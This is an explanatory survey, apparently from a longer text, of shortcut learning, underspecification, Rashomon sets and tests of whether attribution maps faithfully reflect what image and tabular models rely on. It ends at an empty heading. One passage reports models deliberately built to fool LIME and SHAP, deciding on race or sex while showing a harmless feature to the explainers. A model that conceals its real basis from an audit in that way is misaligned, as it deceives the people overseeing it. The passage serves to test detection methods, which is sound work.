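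Medical imaging models can lose a little or a lot of performance when tested on scans from a new source. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 5,478 prostate MRI examinations from 13 European centres. Models trained on scans from one manufacturer or protocol lost an average of 0.05 in AUC when tested on scans from another. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.) Asare's six brain tumour networks scored almost the same on the usual test but very differently on scans from another collection, so their original scores did not help predict which would still perform well.

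The networks that held up are the best evidence for the objection, and they deserve more trust than the others. But a model can also pass an external test by using a shortcut that works there too. In the two-cue example, if a second hospital used the marker in nearly the same way and it agreed with the label in 90% of cases, the marker rule would score 90% there and still beat the core cue. DeGrave and colleagues found this was a realistic possibility for COVID-19. Networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back or from back to front, in images from new hospitals as well as familiar ones. If either is correlated with the disease in both places, a classifier can use it and keep its accuracy. The researchers warn that external tests alone may therefore miss models that rely on shortcuts.

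Varied tests only partly justify inferring sound reasons from a high score. A high score on one test rules out reliance on shortcuts that fail on that test, but gives little information about shortcuts that still work there. An evaluator who knows the likely shortcuts and tests on data where each one gives the wrong answer has much better evidence than one who has a single external score.

### Encoding a feature without using it

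A model that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the core feature. McCoy and colleagues noticed this when they tested BERT on pairs of sentences with subject and object swapped, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". BERT was wrong every time about whether the first implied the second, although other work had shown that the same version of BERT did well on a task that requires telling subject from object. It apparently had the grammatical information but did not use it to judge implication.

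Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested the idea in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. The last layer of a typical image network computes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers extract. The researchers took networks that had learned to rely on the background in the waterbird photographs, froze every layer except the last, and retrained that layer on a small set of images in which background and bird type were no longer correlated. Worst-group accuracy rose from about 75% to about 93%. Because the earlier layers had not changed, they must already have encoded the birds well enough to classify them, and the original last layer had given too much weight to the background.

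The probability model in the two-cue example works in the same way. It has a weight of 1.73 for the shadow and 2.94 for the marker, and its label always follows the marker. Setting the marker's weight to zero turns the model into the rule that is right in 85% of cases everywhere. A researcher who inspected the original model would find a sizeable weight on the shadow, even though the shadow never determined a label. So evidence that a network encodes the tumour in a scan does not show that its diagnosis depends on the tumour. Testing this requires changing the tumour, or the network's representation of it, and seeing whether the diagnosis changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the letters on X-rays.

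## Models with equal scores and different reasons

In the hospital example, the marker predicted the test labels better than the shadow did, so the score favoured the shortcut. A score can also favour neither cue. Suppose that the shadow and the marker agree with each other in every training and test case, and that both are right in 90% of them. Write the shadow as $x_1$ and the marker as $x_2$, each equal to +1 if it points to pneumonia and −1 if it does not. Now take all the models that answer "pneumonia" when

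$$s = a x_1 + (1-a)x_2$$

is positive, where $a$ is some number between 0 and 1. Because $x_1 = x_2$ throughout the data, $s = x_1$ whatever $a$ is. All these models have the same outputs, the same loss and an accuracy of 90%, and more cases from the same source would not separate them.

Data from a new hospital might distinguish these models if the cues sometimes disagree there. When they disagree, $s = (2a-1)x_1$, so the predicted label follows the shadow if $a$ is above ½ and the marker if $a$ is below ½. If the shadow is still right 90% of the time but the marker only half the time, models with $a$ above ½ keep their accuracy of 90% and models with $a$ below ½ fall to 50%.

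### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many different models that perform about equally well on held-out data from the training source. The model the developer gets then depends on something unrelated to the task, such as the random seed that sets a network's starting weights.

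They contrast underspecification with structural failure, where the best-scoring model has to use a spurious feature, as in the original hospital example. Retraining should produce much the same defect every time if the failure is structural, but defects that vary from run to run if the cause is underspecification.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for such variation by training the same networks repeatedly with different seeds. Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, had an average accuracy of 75.9% on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, about twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones. But the average drop in accuracy was much larger than the differences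 between copies, so most of the drop was common to all of them, and underspecification explains only the differences.

Their genetic example most closely resembles the two agreeing cues. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so a model that predicts a trait from a person's genes can use any one variant from a cluster. The researchers built 1,000 linear models of eye pressure by picking different variants from each cluster. The models did about equally well on British participants in a large health database, but their performance varied far more on non-British participants. The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135.

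Models with similar accuracy can also differ in how much they rely on a particular shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT to work out which person a pronoun refers to, and all of them had accuracies between 96.0% and 96.5%. The researchers then measured how much a pronoun's gender changed the probability that each version linked it to a given profession. The correlation between this effect and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the versions. Some versions therefore relied on occupational stereotypes much more than others, despite their nearly equal accuracy.

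### The Rashomon set

Statisticians call the existence of many good but different models the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses give different accounts of one encounter. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define the Rashomon set as all the models in a chosen class $\mathcal{F}$ whose expected loss is at most $\epsilon$ above that of a reference model:

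$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathbb{E}L(f,Z) \le \mathbb{E}L(f_{\text{ref}},Z) + \epsilon\}$$

Here $Z$ is a random case with its label, and $L$ is the loss. Underspecification is a property of a training pipeline, while the Rashomon set contains every good model in the class, whether or not training would produce it.

Fisher and colleagues measure a model's reliance on a feature by scrambling that feature across cases and dividing the new loss by the old one. A ratio of 1 means no reliance. They find the lowest and highest ratios in the Rashomon set. In the example with agreeing cues, if the loss is the error rate and half the patients have pneumonia, a model that follows the shadow has an error rate of 10%. Scrambling the shadow raises it to 50%, so the ratio is 5. A model that follows the marker has a ratio of 1 for the shadow. The ratio for the shadow therefore ranges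 from 1 to 5, as does the ratio for the marker.

A good score is evidence that a model relies on a particular cue when even the lowest ratio in the range is high. If the lowest ratio for the shadow were 3, every good model in the class would rely on the shadow. Even in the example, scrambling both cues together raises every good model's error rate to 50%, so a good score establishes that a model uses at least one of the cues, but not which one.

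Such ranges are hard to get for the models people most want to check. Fisher and colleagues could bound them for linear and kernel models but described the calculation for neural networks as an open problem. The range also depends on the chosen model class, since a wider class may contain a good model that ignores the feature.

### Identical labels, different attributions

Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared the attributions of different models on cases to which they gave the same label. Thackshanaramana trained four decision-tree models and one logistic regression, which is a linear model, on each of 24 tabular datasets from fields such as medicine, credit and criminal justice. The models' average accuracies ranged from 79.2% to 82.7%. Thackshanaramana then took only the test cases on which all five models agreed, an average of 68.3%, and ranked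 the features in each case by their SHAP values.

Of the 93,510 pairwise comparisons, 35.4% had a rank correlation below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and the logistic regression. The differences also affected the features people would notice. For 200 people, a tree model and the logistic regression made the same income-class predictions, but the tree model mostly gave the highest values to marital status, relationship and occupation, and the logistic regression to education, sex and age.

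Thackshanaramana explains the gap using an outcome that depends on the product of education and experience. A tree model can learn that experience raises the outcome more for people with more education. A linear model can only approximate the product, using separate weights for education, experience and any features correlated with them. The two models can still agree on who is above a threshold.

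Numbers make this easier to follow. Suppose that education and experience are each 5 or 15 years, that working in a city adds 55 to a person's score and working elsewhere subtracts 55, and that all combinations are equally common. One model's score is education × experience plus the city term. The other uses the best linear approximation to the product, 10 × education + 10 × experience − 100, plus the same city term. Both have an average score of 100 and label everyone above it a high earner. For a city worker with 15 years of each, the exact SHAP values are:

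| Model | Education | Experience | City | Total above average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 62.5 | 62.5 | 55 | 180 |
| Linear | 50 | 50 | 55 | 155 |

The city is the least important feature in the product model and the most important in the linear one. Yet both models classify a person as a high earner exactly when at least two of the three features are favourable, so their labels match for all eight possible kinds of person.

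Thackshanaramana also offers a theorem for cases where the true relationship contains at least one interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Formally, the mixed derivative $\partial^2 f^*/\partial x_i \partial x_j$ is nonzero somewhere. Under the theorem, tree models then agree with each other more than with linear models, by a margin that does not vanish with more data. The proof uses the fact that a feature's SHAP value depends on the other features in a tree model that has learned the interaction, but not in a linear model.

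The assumption is too weak to support that conclusion. If education and experience were the only features in the example, the two models would always rank them in the same order, because the interaction adds the same amount to both SHAP values (12.5 for the worker in the table). The ranking changed only because the city's SHAP value lay between 50 and 62.5. An interaction can change the ranking, and probably often does in tables with many features, but it does not always do so.

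### What the disagreement proves

Shapley values depend on a model only through its expected outputs when some features are known. If two models give the same output for every possible input, and the calculation uses the same background data to stand in for unknown features, their exact Shapley values must be equal. If the exact values differ when the background data is the same, the models must be different functions, so these results don't show that attributions are arbitrary. The models may differ in the scores behind their labels, or on inputs that do not occur in the data.

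The product and linear models give different scores, 280 and 255 for the worker in the table. Their labels, coded as 0 and 1, are the same function of the features, so applying SHAP to the labels instead of the scores would give each feature 1/6 in both models.

Thackshanaramana's models gave different labels on a third of the test cases, which the comparison left out. The study's proof uses the fact that SHAP values depend only on the function and the distribution of the features. In a further experiment, two copies of one tree model were trained on the same data with different seeds, and their SHAP values had a rank correlation of exactly 1. The seed changes very little under that model's default settings, so the copies were probably identical, and the result mainly confirms that the same function gets the same SHAP values.

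Some of the gap between tree and linear models may also come from the software. Thackshanaramana used one SHAP algorithm for the trees and another for the logistic regression, and the two can fill in unknown features differently. This difference cannot explain the disagreement among the tree models, which all used the same algorithm.

When one model's attribution cites marital status and another's cites education, both may be correct about their own model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set. This is a serious problem for a scientist who wants to learn what determines income. It matters less to an applicant whom a bank has turned down, because the applicant needs to know about the particular model the bank used.

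### Predicting which images look authentic

The same problem affects research that uses networks to study people. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, used 1,367 AI-generated images that 25 people had rated for how authentic they looked. They froze six pretrained image networks and trained a small add-on for each to predict the average rating, repeating the training ten times with different seeds and data splits. Correlations between the predictions and the ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.63. Because the ratings were noisy, even a perfect model could have reached only about 0.82.

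Attribution maps were stable within each architecture. Grad-CAM maps from the ten versions had an average correlation of 0.99 for four of the networks, 0.85 for EfficientNetB3 and 0.78 for DenseNet161. Agreement between architectures was much weaker. It was low to moderate for Grad-CAM, low for LIME, and close to zero for a method that masks small patches of the image, except between two closely related networks, VGG16 and VGG19. The stability within architectures is less impressive because the pretrained layers were fixed and only the add-on could vary. Still, a researcher who retrained a single architecture could get the same map every time and wrongly conclude that it shows the cue people use.

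The people had also rated the technical quality of the images, and the two kinds of rating had a correlation of 0.84. A network could therefore predict authenticity fairly well by tracking quality alone. Re Depaolini and Hasson checked this with a partial correlation, which measures how closely predictions and authenticity ratings go together after removing what quality explains in each:

| Network | Correlation with authenticity | Correlation with quality | Correlation with authenticity after removing quality |
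|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.20 |

If VGG19 tracked only quality, its correlation with authenticity would be about 0.84 × 0.63 = 0.53, close to the actual 0.56. For EfficientNetB3 the same calculation gives 0.39, well below the actual 0.50. EfficientNetB3 has the lowest correlation with the ratings of all six networks, but its predictions reflect something specific to authenticity that those of the VGG networks don't. The table therefore shows that similar scores can come from different information. Tracking quality isn't clearly a shortcut here, since people may also judge an image's authenticity partly by its quality.

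### Whether explanations can tell the models apart

When several models score equally well, a developer might choose between them by their explanations. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, argue that common ways of grading explanations defeat this purpose. Many compare each explanation with a fixed answer, such as the part of a picture that contains the object, so the same explanation scores well for every model, including models that used something else. Grading against a linear model's own weights can have a similar effect. If one model has weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and another has 0.5 and 0.3, a method that checks only the order and sign of the features will give any explanation the same mark for both.

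Rawal and colleagues want explanations to differ when models work differently on real cases, and to stay the same when models differ only on artificial inputs. Their measure, AXE, keeps only the features that an explanation ranks highest for a given case. It then finds the real cases most similar on those features and uses the labels the model gave them to predict its label for the given case. Explanations score high if these predictions are usually right.

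AXE, a measure of explanation quality, was tested on models designed to deceive LIME or SHAP. Each model based its decisions on race or sex in real cases but switched to a harmless feature on the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP creates, so that the explanation would name the harmless feature instead. In all ten tests, AXE gave its highest score to the explanation that named race or sex. A method that changes the supposedly important features and measures the effect on the output passed seven of the tests, and one that changes the supposedly unimportant features passed three.

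However, AXE cannot tell the two explanations apart when the cues always agree. The most similar cases by shadow are also the most similar by marker, so both explanations get the same score for every value of $a$. SHAP has the same problem if it fills in unknown features only from real cases that match the known ones, because it then gives each cue half the credit whatever $a$ is. If it fills them in independently, it correctly attributes $a$ to the shadow and $1-a$ to the marker for a patient with both cues positive (again with half the patients ill). But this requires running the model on combinations that never occur in the data, and the deceptive models exploit such inputs.

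Which behaviour matters depends on the purpose. An auditor of past decisions can reasonably ignore what a model would do with impossible applicants, but a hospital that buys a model trained elsewhere has to consider combinations missing from the training data, because they may turn up among its own patients. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) describes programs that choose a series of actions. They behaved identically in their original environment but had different attributions, and they behaved differently once the environment changed.

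### Several sound reasons

A defender of the first premise can accept all these results and still argue that all the models may have sound reasons. Real objects have many distinguishing features, and two models that rely on different ones can both be right for good reasons.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, give the example of a car, which a network can recognise by its headlights, wheels or windows. They trained ten image networks that differed only in their random seeds, and heatmaps showed that the networks picked out different parts of the same cars. In a simplified model of such data, each class has two features. Both appear in 80% of cases, and each appears alone in 10%. A network quickly learns one of the two, depending on its random starting weights. That gets 90% of the training cases right,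 and those cases then have almost no further influence on training. The network memorises the remaining 10% without learning the other feature, so it ends with 100% training accuracy and 90% test accuracy.

If different networks learn different features, averaging their outputs should help, because one network can recognise what another misses. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Allen-Zhu and Li's ten networks had an average accuracy of 71.7%, and their combined output reached 76.9%. In Re Depaolini and Hasson's study, the average of 60 models correlated with the authenticity ratings at 0.73, well above the correlation for any single architecture. This fits the idea that the models held different useful information, although averaging could also help by cancelling errors unrelated to that information.

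The reply is right that disagreement between attributions is not evidence of a shortcut, since one network can rely on wheels and another on windows, and both are sound reasons. Agreement is not evidence of soundness either. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) trained networks on images in which several cues predicted the label equally well, then tested them on images in which the cues disagreed. On pictures of simple shapes, every architecture relied almost entirely on colour, and the ranking of the cues hardly changed with the starting weights. If colour had been the spurious cue, retraining would have repeatedly produced the same shortcut.

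Distinguishing a redundant core feature from a shortcut requires two kinds of evidence. One comes from testing the model on inputs in which the cues disagree or one is missing. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports such tests on networks trained on images whose texture strongly predicted the class. The networks had high accuracy when texture and object matched, but often failed when the texture indicated the wrong class or was suppressed.

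Such failures show what a model depends on, but not that the dependence is unsound. A network that recognises cars by their wheels will also fail on a car photographed from the front. To judge soundness, a developer also needs to know how often the cue goes with the true label in the settings where the model will be used, which can be measured without the model. Wheels will go with cars in the next city much as they did in the last. A hospital's marker goes with pneumonia only while that hospital's staff and patients stay as they are, and a developer can check this by counting marked films at other hospitals. A model that follows the cue has a sound reason if the link holds, even if equally accurate models follow something else, and a shortcut if it doesn't. The developer has to identify the cue before counting, and in images that usually means relying on an attribution.

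## Whether an attribution shows what the model used

The argument's second premise is that a model's attributions are faithful, meaning that they show the features the model uses. Readers can't confirm this by looking at a heatmap, because an unfaithful one can look just as convincing. Researchers have therefore devised tests that compare attributions with the model's behaviour, though these tests also have weaknesses.

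### Faithful maps and plausible maps

Suppose that several classifiers sort brain scans into tumour and healthy. Some rely on the tumour and others on patient details printed at the edge of the scan. A heatmap for a scan with a tumour can then be faithful or not, and plausible or not:

| | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The classifier relies on the tumour, and the map covers the tumour | The classifier relies on the printed details, and the map covers them |
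| Unfaithful | The classifier relies on the printed details, but the map covers the tumour | The classifier relies on the tumour, but the map covers an empty corner |

A faithful but implausible map is useful because it exposes a bad model. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026), of the US Food and Drug Administration, describe a similar case in *Evaluating Explainability*, where a map would score badly against a tumour mask even though it correctly reflects how the flawed classifier works.

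A plausible but unfaithful map hides the same flaw. Jacovi and Goldberg describe one way to produce explanations with this weakness, by training a separate program on reasons that people have written and having it write a reason for each of the classifier's decisions. Its reasons will sound like a person's, regardless of how the classifier reached its decision.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human ratings or human-marked answers. People need an attribution map because they don't already understand the model, so they can only judge whether the map matches what the model ought to do. Lago and colleagues recommend checking plausibility before faithfulness and sending experts only the methods that pass both, which saves the experts' time. But if the classifier is flawed, this order could discard the method that exposes the flaw.

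### Deleting and inserting features

If a map ranks the pixels correctly, removing the top-ranked ones should change the model's output quickly. The deletion test blanks out pixels in order of rank and tracks the probability $p$ that the model gives to the class $c$ it originally predicted. The insertion test starts from a blank image and adds pixels in the same order. Each score is the area under the resulting curve:

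$$\text{Deletion} = \int_0^1 p(c \mid x \text{ without its top } f)\,df, \qquad \text{Insertion} = \int_0^1 p(c \mid \text{only the top } f \text{ of } x)\,df$$

Here $f$ is the fraction of pixels removed or added. Low deletion scores and high insertion scores are good. For example, if an image has ten equal patches and a model uses only one of them, the model might give the class a probability of 0.9 when that patch is visible and 0.1 when it isn't. With straight lines between the steps, the deletion score is 0.14 for a map that ranks the patch first and 0.86 for a map that ranks it last. A random ranking averages 0.50.

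Two related measures use a single cut-off instead of a curve. If $r$ is the set of top-ranked features, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(c \mid x) - p(c \mid x \text{ without } r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(c \mid x) - p(c \mid r \text{ alone})$$

A good map has high comprehensiveness, because removing the features it highlights greatly lowers the model's confidence, and sufficiency near zero, because keeping only those features barely changes it. In the example, a map that highlights the right patch has a comprehensiveness of 0.8 and a sufficiency of 0.

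These measures can disagree when features are redundant. Suppose a model gives pneumonia a probability of 0.9 if an X-ray has a shadow or a hospital marker, and 0.1 if it has neither. On an X-ray with both, the marker alone has a sufficiency of 0, which is the best score, but also a comprehensiveness of 0, which is the score it would get if the model ignored it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such tests assume each part of the input contributes independently, which is not true here.

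A more general problem is that images with blanked-out parts are unlike the images the model was trained on. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a network correctly labelled "tumor". When the researchers masked irrelevant parts of the scan, the label changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. In general, masking made the network more likely to label scans "healthy", even when the researchers left the central patches most likely to contain the tumour unmasked. A deletion test on such a network would count irrelevant patches as important. LIME and SHAP have the same problem, since they also run the model on inputs with missing parts.

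Sridhar and colleagues improved the sufficiency of LIME and SHAP attributions on brain scans with a correction that takes little compute. They leave the classifier unchanged and learn a linear adjustment of its output scores, so that its labels for masked scans match its labels for the complete ones. But the adjustment is trained to produce the original label even when the mask covers the tumour, and the attributions describe the corrected model, which may differ from the one a hospital uses.

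### Removing features and retraining

Another way to handle strange inputs is to train a new model on them. In remove-and-retrain, which Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019, the researcher removes the top-ranked pixels from all the images, trains a new network on what is left and measures its accuracy. If the pixels mattered, accuracy should fall. Hooker and colleagues found that many popular attribution methods did no better on this test than a random ranking.

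Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, argue that the retraining test is mostly at fault. It measures how much information about the label remains in the images, and the original model may not have used all of it. If the shadow and the marker always agree and the model relies on the marker, a faithful attribution highlights the marker. When the researcher removes the marker and retrains, the new model can learn the shadow and be just as accurate, so the faithful attribution gets the worst possible result.

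Negative attributions cause a further problem for the test. Suppose a network's scores for "car" and "lorry" are equal, and a wheel adds 1 to the score for "car" and 2 to the score for "lorry". The probability of "car" falls from 50% to 27%, so in a picture of a car the wheel gets a negative attribution. The test first removes the parts of the picture with the highest attributions, which leaves the wheel in place, and the new network can learn to recognise cars by it.

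Cai and colleagues propose keeping the top-ranked pixels and removing the rest. They also retrain only the network's last layer, so that the features it extracts stay the same. They then compare the accuracy with that of a second version, which removes the pixels with the largest attributions, positive or negative. A random ranking would show no gap between the two. For two networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the gaps (as areas between the accuracy curves) were as follows:

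| Method | ResNet50 (convolutional) | SwinT (transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 2.8 | −5.0 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 9.6 | 14.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 21.5 | 3.3 |
| Integrated Gradients with smoothing | 30.1 | 30.1 |

Integrated Gradients did well on the first network but hardly better than chance on the second, SwinT, while the smoothed version did well on both. This is some of the best recent evidence that attributions can pick out pixels a model relies on. However, part of the case for the new test is that it ranks Integrated Gradients highest on smaller datasets, as Cai and colleagues expected on theoretical grounds. That is somewhat circular if the test is meant to check the theory. The poor result on SwinT at least shows that the test does not automatically favour the method.

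### Randomising the weights

A heatmap that explains what a network has learned should change if that learning is removed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this in two ways. First, they randomised a network's weights layer by layer, from the output back to the input, and compared each new map with the original. Second, they trained a new network on shuffled labels. It memorised them, with a training accuracy above 95%, but could only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

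Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM passed both checks. Guided Backprop, a variant of gradient saliency that discards negative signals as it works back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using any model. The network trained on shuffled labels had learned nothing useful about digits, yet Guided Backprop still produced a plausible map for it, highlighting most of a handwritten digit.

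With Integrated Gradients, the signs of the attributions soon lost any relation to the original ones, but the outline of a bird stayed visible after many layers had been randomized. The method multiplies the gradients by the difference between the input and the baseline, so the shape of the input shows through almost regardless of the gradients. Someone who only looked at the pictures could easily have missed the change.

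The choice of images affects these results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the weight test with pictures that contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backprop then highlighted the right object, its maps differed from those of a random network, and it passed the test. When a picture has one object on a plain background, an outline of that object may be the correct map for the trained network and also the map that a random network produces.

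Papers on newer methods often report that the method passes the weight test, including *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). The latter builds the maps into the network itself and concludes from the test that they show what the model sees. That conclusion is too strong, because the test can rule out a method but cannot establish that its maps are faithful. A method that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern would also pass, since the pattern would change with the weights.

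### Networks with known answers

The most direct test would compare an attribution with the features the model used. Researchers have tried to make this possible by designing images so that they know which features determine the label, but a trained network may not use all of those features. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the label depended on objects in the centre and at the edge of the image, but a network reached 100% training accuracy using only the objects at the edge. An attribution that ignored the centre would have been faithful to this network, but would have been counted as wrong if judged by how the labels were assigned.

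Zhang and colleagues therefore set the network's weights by hand as well. Their main network looks at coloured patches on a dark background and names the colour that covers the most pixels. To detect a colour with red, green and blue values $(R, G, B)$, it computes

$$C(r,g,b) = \text{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big)$$

for each pixel, where $I_R(r)$ is 1 if $r = R$ and 0 otherwise, and likewise for green and blue. The result is 1 only if all three values match. The network then counts the matching pixels. Every pixel in a patch therefore matters equally, counting for the answer if it has the winning colour and against it otherwise.

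They scored each attribution by its precision (the share of the total attribution that falls on pixels that matter) and its recall, and combined the two into an F1 score with a pass mark of 0.5. Whether a method passed depended heavily on its settings:

| Method | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks | Finding the pixels that matter | Telling evidence for the answer from evidence against it |
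| LIME | Dividing the image with a modern segmentation model | Dividing it with one of the older algorithms |
| Integrated Gradients | Using the true background colour as the baseline | Using black |
| Grad-CAM | Finding evidence for the answer, with allowance for blur | Cannot show evidence against it |

The true background colour was (20, 20, 20) on a scale from 0 to 255, which most people would have trouble telling from black. This artificial task has a correct baseline, but nobody knows what the correct baseline would be for an ordinary photograph.

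Zhang and colleagues also used these networks to check the insertion and deletion tests. They ranked the attribution methods by their true scores and by their results on each test, and the correlation between the rankings was 0.42 for insertion and 0.61 for deletion. They then built a network that responds erratically to unfamiliar colours, as trained networks may do, and the correlations fell to 0.02 and 0.47. So the insertion test was practically useless for ranking methods on that network. A hand-built colour counter is very different from a trained tumour classifier, so a method that works on it may still fail elsewhere, though failure on the counter is a reason to doubt the method.

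### An audit of wafer inspection

Semiconductor factories test the chips on each silicon wafer and plot the failures as a map, and classifiers sort these maps by defect pattern. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (May 2026), Jia, Zhao and Li tested the heatmaps of four such classifiers. The dataset has 172,950 labelled wafers in nine classes, and about 85% of the wafers have no defect pattern. They made the heatmaps with Grad-CAM for three of the classifiers. For the fourth, the vision transformer ViT-Tiny, they used Attention Rollout, which combines the attention weights of all the layers to estimate how much each patch of the image contributes to the decision.

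The Grad-CAM maps for a version of ResNet18 had nearly the same blob in the upper left corner for wafers of all nine classes. When a map was laid over the wafer, the wafer showed through, which could make the map seem to follow the defect. The maps for DenseNet121, another convolutional network, had blobs in other corners. The correlation between heatmap and defects was 0.04 for ResNet18 and 0.02 for DenseNet121, compared with 0.32 for ViT-Tiny. Grad-CAM's coarseness may partly explain these results. On these small images, the last stage of the third network, Swin-Tiny, has only 2 by 2 cells.

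Poor agreement with the defects would not matter for faithfulness if the networks had relied on something else in those corners. Jia and colleagues therefore ran the deletion test, setting pixels to zero, the value that stands for the background:

| Network and method | Accuracy | Weighted F1 | Deletion score | Deletion score, random order | Deletion score, 140 shared correct wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
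| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 96.2% | 96.4% | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.554 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 95.7% | 96.0% | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.499 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 95.3% | 95.7% | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.452 |
| ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout | 92.8% | 93.5% | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.216 |

Accuracy and weighted F1 are averages over three training runs, while the deletion scores come from one run of each network. The Grad-CAM rankings for the two convolutional networks were about as good as a random order. The last column covers only the 140 wafers that all four networks labelled correctly, and scores there still ranged from 0.216 to 0.554, so the maps differed in faithfulness on this test even when every network was right. The networks had similar scores for random orders, so the gap probably does not only reflect differences in their confidence.

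ViT-Tiny itself does not necessarily have better reasons. When Jia and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to it, the deletion score was 0.492, no better than random. They also tried RISE, which covers random parts of an image 4,000 times and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the model confident. With RISE, all four networks scored between 0.091 and 0.130. So all four depended on pixels that a method could find, and Grad-CAM had failed to find them. However, RISE has an advantage because it blanks out pixels in much the same way as the deletion test does.

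The result also depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. When Jia and colleagues blurred them instead of setting them to zero, ResNet18 had the best score (0.559) and ViT-Tiny was second to last (0.693). They suggest that blurring a small cluster of defects leaves enough of it for the network to recognise, which would penalise a map that locates the cluster precisely. This is plausible, and zero is a natural replacement on wafers. But most images have no value that means "nothing here", so it's unclear which ranking to believe when two conflict.

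Jia and colleagues repeated the audit on photographs of industrial products in which people had marked the defects. This time, Grad-CAM had better deletion scores than RISE on all three networks where they used it. ViT-Tiny's maps overlapped most with the marked defects, so an inspector would probably have preferred them. But their deletion score, 0.770, was the worst of the four networks' own maps, so by this test they were the least informative about the network.

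### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

People who use heatmaps to check a model often hope to discover a shortcut they had not thought of. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether this works, using knee X-rays, photographs of dogs, and hand X-rays from which networks had to estimate the patient's stage of development. The researchers added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a network as relying on this shortcut if adding the same feature to other images switched more than 85% of them to that class, and as normal if it switched fewer than 10%.

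They then measured how similar each heatmap was to an ideal map that covered only the signal, on a scale where 1 means identical. For hand X-rays with a tag, the average similarities were:

| Method | Network relies on the tag | Network ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 |

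The heatmaps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, so a user who already suspected the tag could find support by looking at images containing it. But the heatmaps also highlighted the tag quite strongly when the network ignored it, which could lead the user to reject a sound model. The methods had trouble with the blurred background even when the researchers knew to look for it.

Images without the signal are the relevant test for users who don't suspect a problem. The researchers compared heatmaps on such images from networks that relied on the signal and from normal networks, and concluded that the maps didn't clearly reveal the reliance. In a study with 200 participants, none of the explanations led people who hadn't been warned to conclusively reject the faulty networks.

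In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that similarity scores of this kind are hard to interpret. They trained 200 networks on images of simple shapes, planting a signal in the training data for 100 of them. They then trained another classifier to tell from a single heatmap which kind of network had produced it. On networks it had not seen, its accuracy was 80% when the signal was a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was 84% to 90% even on images that belonged to the affected class but lacked the signal.

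So the heatmaps contained information about the shortcut, though often in a form that people could not see. But the classifier had learned from thousands of labeled heatmaps, all from networks with or without that same signal. A user who doesn't suspect a shortcut has no such examples, so the reply shows that the information exists but doesn't give the user a way to extract it.

### Impossibility results

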